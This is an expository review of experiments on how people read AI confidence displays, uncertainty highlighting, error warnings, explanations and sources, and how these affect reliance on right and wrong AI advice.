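People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though numbers seem more precise than words. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight AI users described how they would read one. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already double-checked, so she would not need to. A high percentage on a wrong answer would therefore falsely reassure her.

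The same researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw an indicator, such as a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or icons for the sources. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

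On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so the low-confidence marks slightly lowered trust in both. People also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, again at 3.77 and 3.62. They were looking at someone else's question and had nothing to decide, so they may have read the answers less carefully than a person about to take the drug.

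An assistant can also highlight individual words to show uncertainty. A language model builds text from short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. The simplest method is to highlight tokens that had a low probability. But a low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. A model might split the probability between "no significant difference" and "no significant effect", which are both fine, and then assign a high probability to the wrong number of patients.

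In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI code completions. Highlighting the least probable tokens gave them no benefit over code without highlighting. Highlighting the tokens that another model predicted a programmer would edit led to faster work and more targeted edits. The second method probably worked better because it predicted what the programmers needed to know. That method would have to predict real mistakes to catch the faulty page-counting code, since `items // per_page` is such a common expression that a model could well assign a high probability to every token in it.

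Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting by token probability on people who had already given their own answer. This is the 400-person experiment in which indirect advice reduced overreliance in some settings. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. A separate group saw a disclaimer under each piece of advice that asked them to verify it because the AI might not know their context. The table covers cases in which the advice disagreed with the person's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

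| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Disclaimer under the advice | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Highlighting mainly made people more reluctant to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Only the drop in following wrong advice was statistically significant, but the drop for right advice was nearly the same size. People who saw the highlights also spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

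### Warnings that apply to everything

The disclaimer looks better, but the evidence is weak. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, and Bo and colleagues report a significant improvement in the ratio of the two rates (p = 0.04). The researchers compared this ratio between the control group and three other groups, on the logic questions and at three thresholds on a second task. One of these 12 comparisons was significant, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone.

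On the second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, the disclaimer mostly reduced reliance on the AI's advice, good or bad. The share of people who almost completely adopted the AI's figure fell from 47% to 39% when the advice was better than their own estimate, and from 32% to 21% when it was not.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a larger series of experiments that tested warnings on a simpler task. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended a classification for each of 60 images. It was always wrong about one type of image, a sixth of the total, and right about the rest. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

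In the first experiment, some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that never used the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the images. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

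| Experiment and message | AI wrong | AI right, similar difficulty | Same type as "AI wrong", after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
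| 3: no AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned people copied fewer of the AI's mistakes and made hardly any more errors where it was right. The warnings therefore helped people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than reducing acceptance generally. But checking was easy in this task. In the third experiment, people without the AI misclassified only 4% of the images that it got wrong, so anyone who doubted a recommendation could usually tell whether it was right by looking at the cells. In the earlier notation, s, the chance that a check exposes an invalid suggestion, was close to 1. A warning that persuades a student to look harder at an invented reference will help less if the reference looks real.

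The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute still conclude that it protected people afterwards, because unwarned people went on making significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, whereas warned people did not. However, testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

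The data also do not fully support their advice to state the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. Students told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those told "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Ignorance of the error rate was also not the main problem. Students who received no information about accuracy copied the most mistakes, yet they estimated afterwards that 22.3% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 16.7%.

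A visible warning is not always enough to stop people from accepting wrong AI feedback. All the students in the trial by Tao and colleagues saw a note that AI can make mistakes, but those who only had to click to accept a suggestion still accepted most of the flawed ones. The note may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no group without it for comparison.

More detailed information about AI risks may not solve the problem either. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards describing the risks of language models. The 500 participants then read example conversations about health. The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by almost half a standard deviation, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. But overall, people who saw the cards were no more confident that they could decide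 when to rely on AI. Compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew more about AI felt more confident, and those who liked analytical thinking less felt less confident. The study measured people's confidence in their own judgment but did not test whether anyone followed wrong advice.

### Warnings about one suggestion

A standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" appears beside every suggestion, so it doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. People can learn from it that q, the share of invalid suggestions, is above zero, and it may prompt them to check. The notice can help them distinguish valid suggestions from invalid ones only through those checks. If people cannot check, it can only make them more suspicious of every suggestion. People may also stop noticing it after seeing it hundreds of times, which short experiments cannot detect.

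Even the statement that 20% of a particular system's recommendations are wrong is a standing notice in this sense, because it applies equally to each recommendation.

A warning is specific to a suggestion if it appears only on some suggestions, for a reason connected with their quality, such as "No library catalogue lists this reference." Such a warning gives the reviser evidence against one suggestion and leaves her free to accept the rest. It is also a kind of confidence display, so it has to be accurate. In the earlier example with 100 suggestions, warnings on the 20 low-confidence ones would be justified for 12 and false alarms for 8.

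The reviser also has to understand the warning well enough to act on it. About a third of the warned developers in Naiakshina's password experiment did not. If a warning identifies the fault without giving a sound alternative, people may follow another bad suggestion. A warning against MD5, for example, should also recommend bcrypt.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), an influential early experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, right or wrong. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI, but the explanations, which should let people see whether advice makes sense, added no further improvement.

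Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

A recent experiment with radiologists seems at first to contradict Bansal's result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

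Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation (0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. The rates at which doctors gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this conclusion. The ranges in the table cover both correct and incorrect model explanations.

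| Format | Model's diagnosis correct | Doctors agreed when it was right | Doctors agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Doctors agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw little explanation, so the reasoning did not clearly help them reject mistakes. It may have made them more willing to accept right diagnoses, which would mean they got better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. However, the rates are not strictly comparable because each format produced errors on different cases.

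Some of the gain also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it correct on one more case in 20. If doctors follow correct diagnoses about 91% of the time, that case could add up to 4.5 percentage points to their accuracy. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this restriction also removed many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the model was right, the reasoning still had an advantage.

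The clearest result of the experiment is that the ranked list did much worse. Doctors usually followed its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where that happened, the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A writing assistant that offers five versions of a sentence could have the same effect on a writer whose original was better than any of them.

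### Explanations and sources that make checking cheaper

An explanation makes advice easier to check when it shows something the reader can verify without trusting the AI, such as the drawn paths in the maze experiments that visibly went through a wall. When judging the explanation takes as much knowledge as judging the advice, it makes the advice more persuasive but no easier to check.

Suppose a paper's methods section correctly gives 412 patients, but its results section gives 421, and an assistant proposes changing the 412 to 421. If the assistant correctly explains that the number of patients should be the same throughout a paper, the writer will agree with the principle and may accept the wrong number. If it also correctly says that each of the two groups had 206 patients, she can add them up, get 412 and reject the change.

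In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is easy to notice without knowing the subject, but it is useful as a warning only if wrong answers contain more contradictions than right ones. Readers will have fewer such clues when a model writes more consistently.

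Sources help mainly when people read them. According to Warren and colleagues, the 2025 experiment found that sources made people more confident and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but still accepted some wrong answers. In Warren's own experiment, where the sources were only icons in a screenshot, people rated answers with icons as the most accurate on average, but the differences between types of indicator were too small to be reliable.

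People may also overstate how much they read. In the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues with medical questions, people who saw the AI's answers said that reading the linked sources themselves had informed 64% to 72% of their final answers, depending on the group, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.
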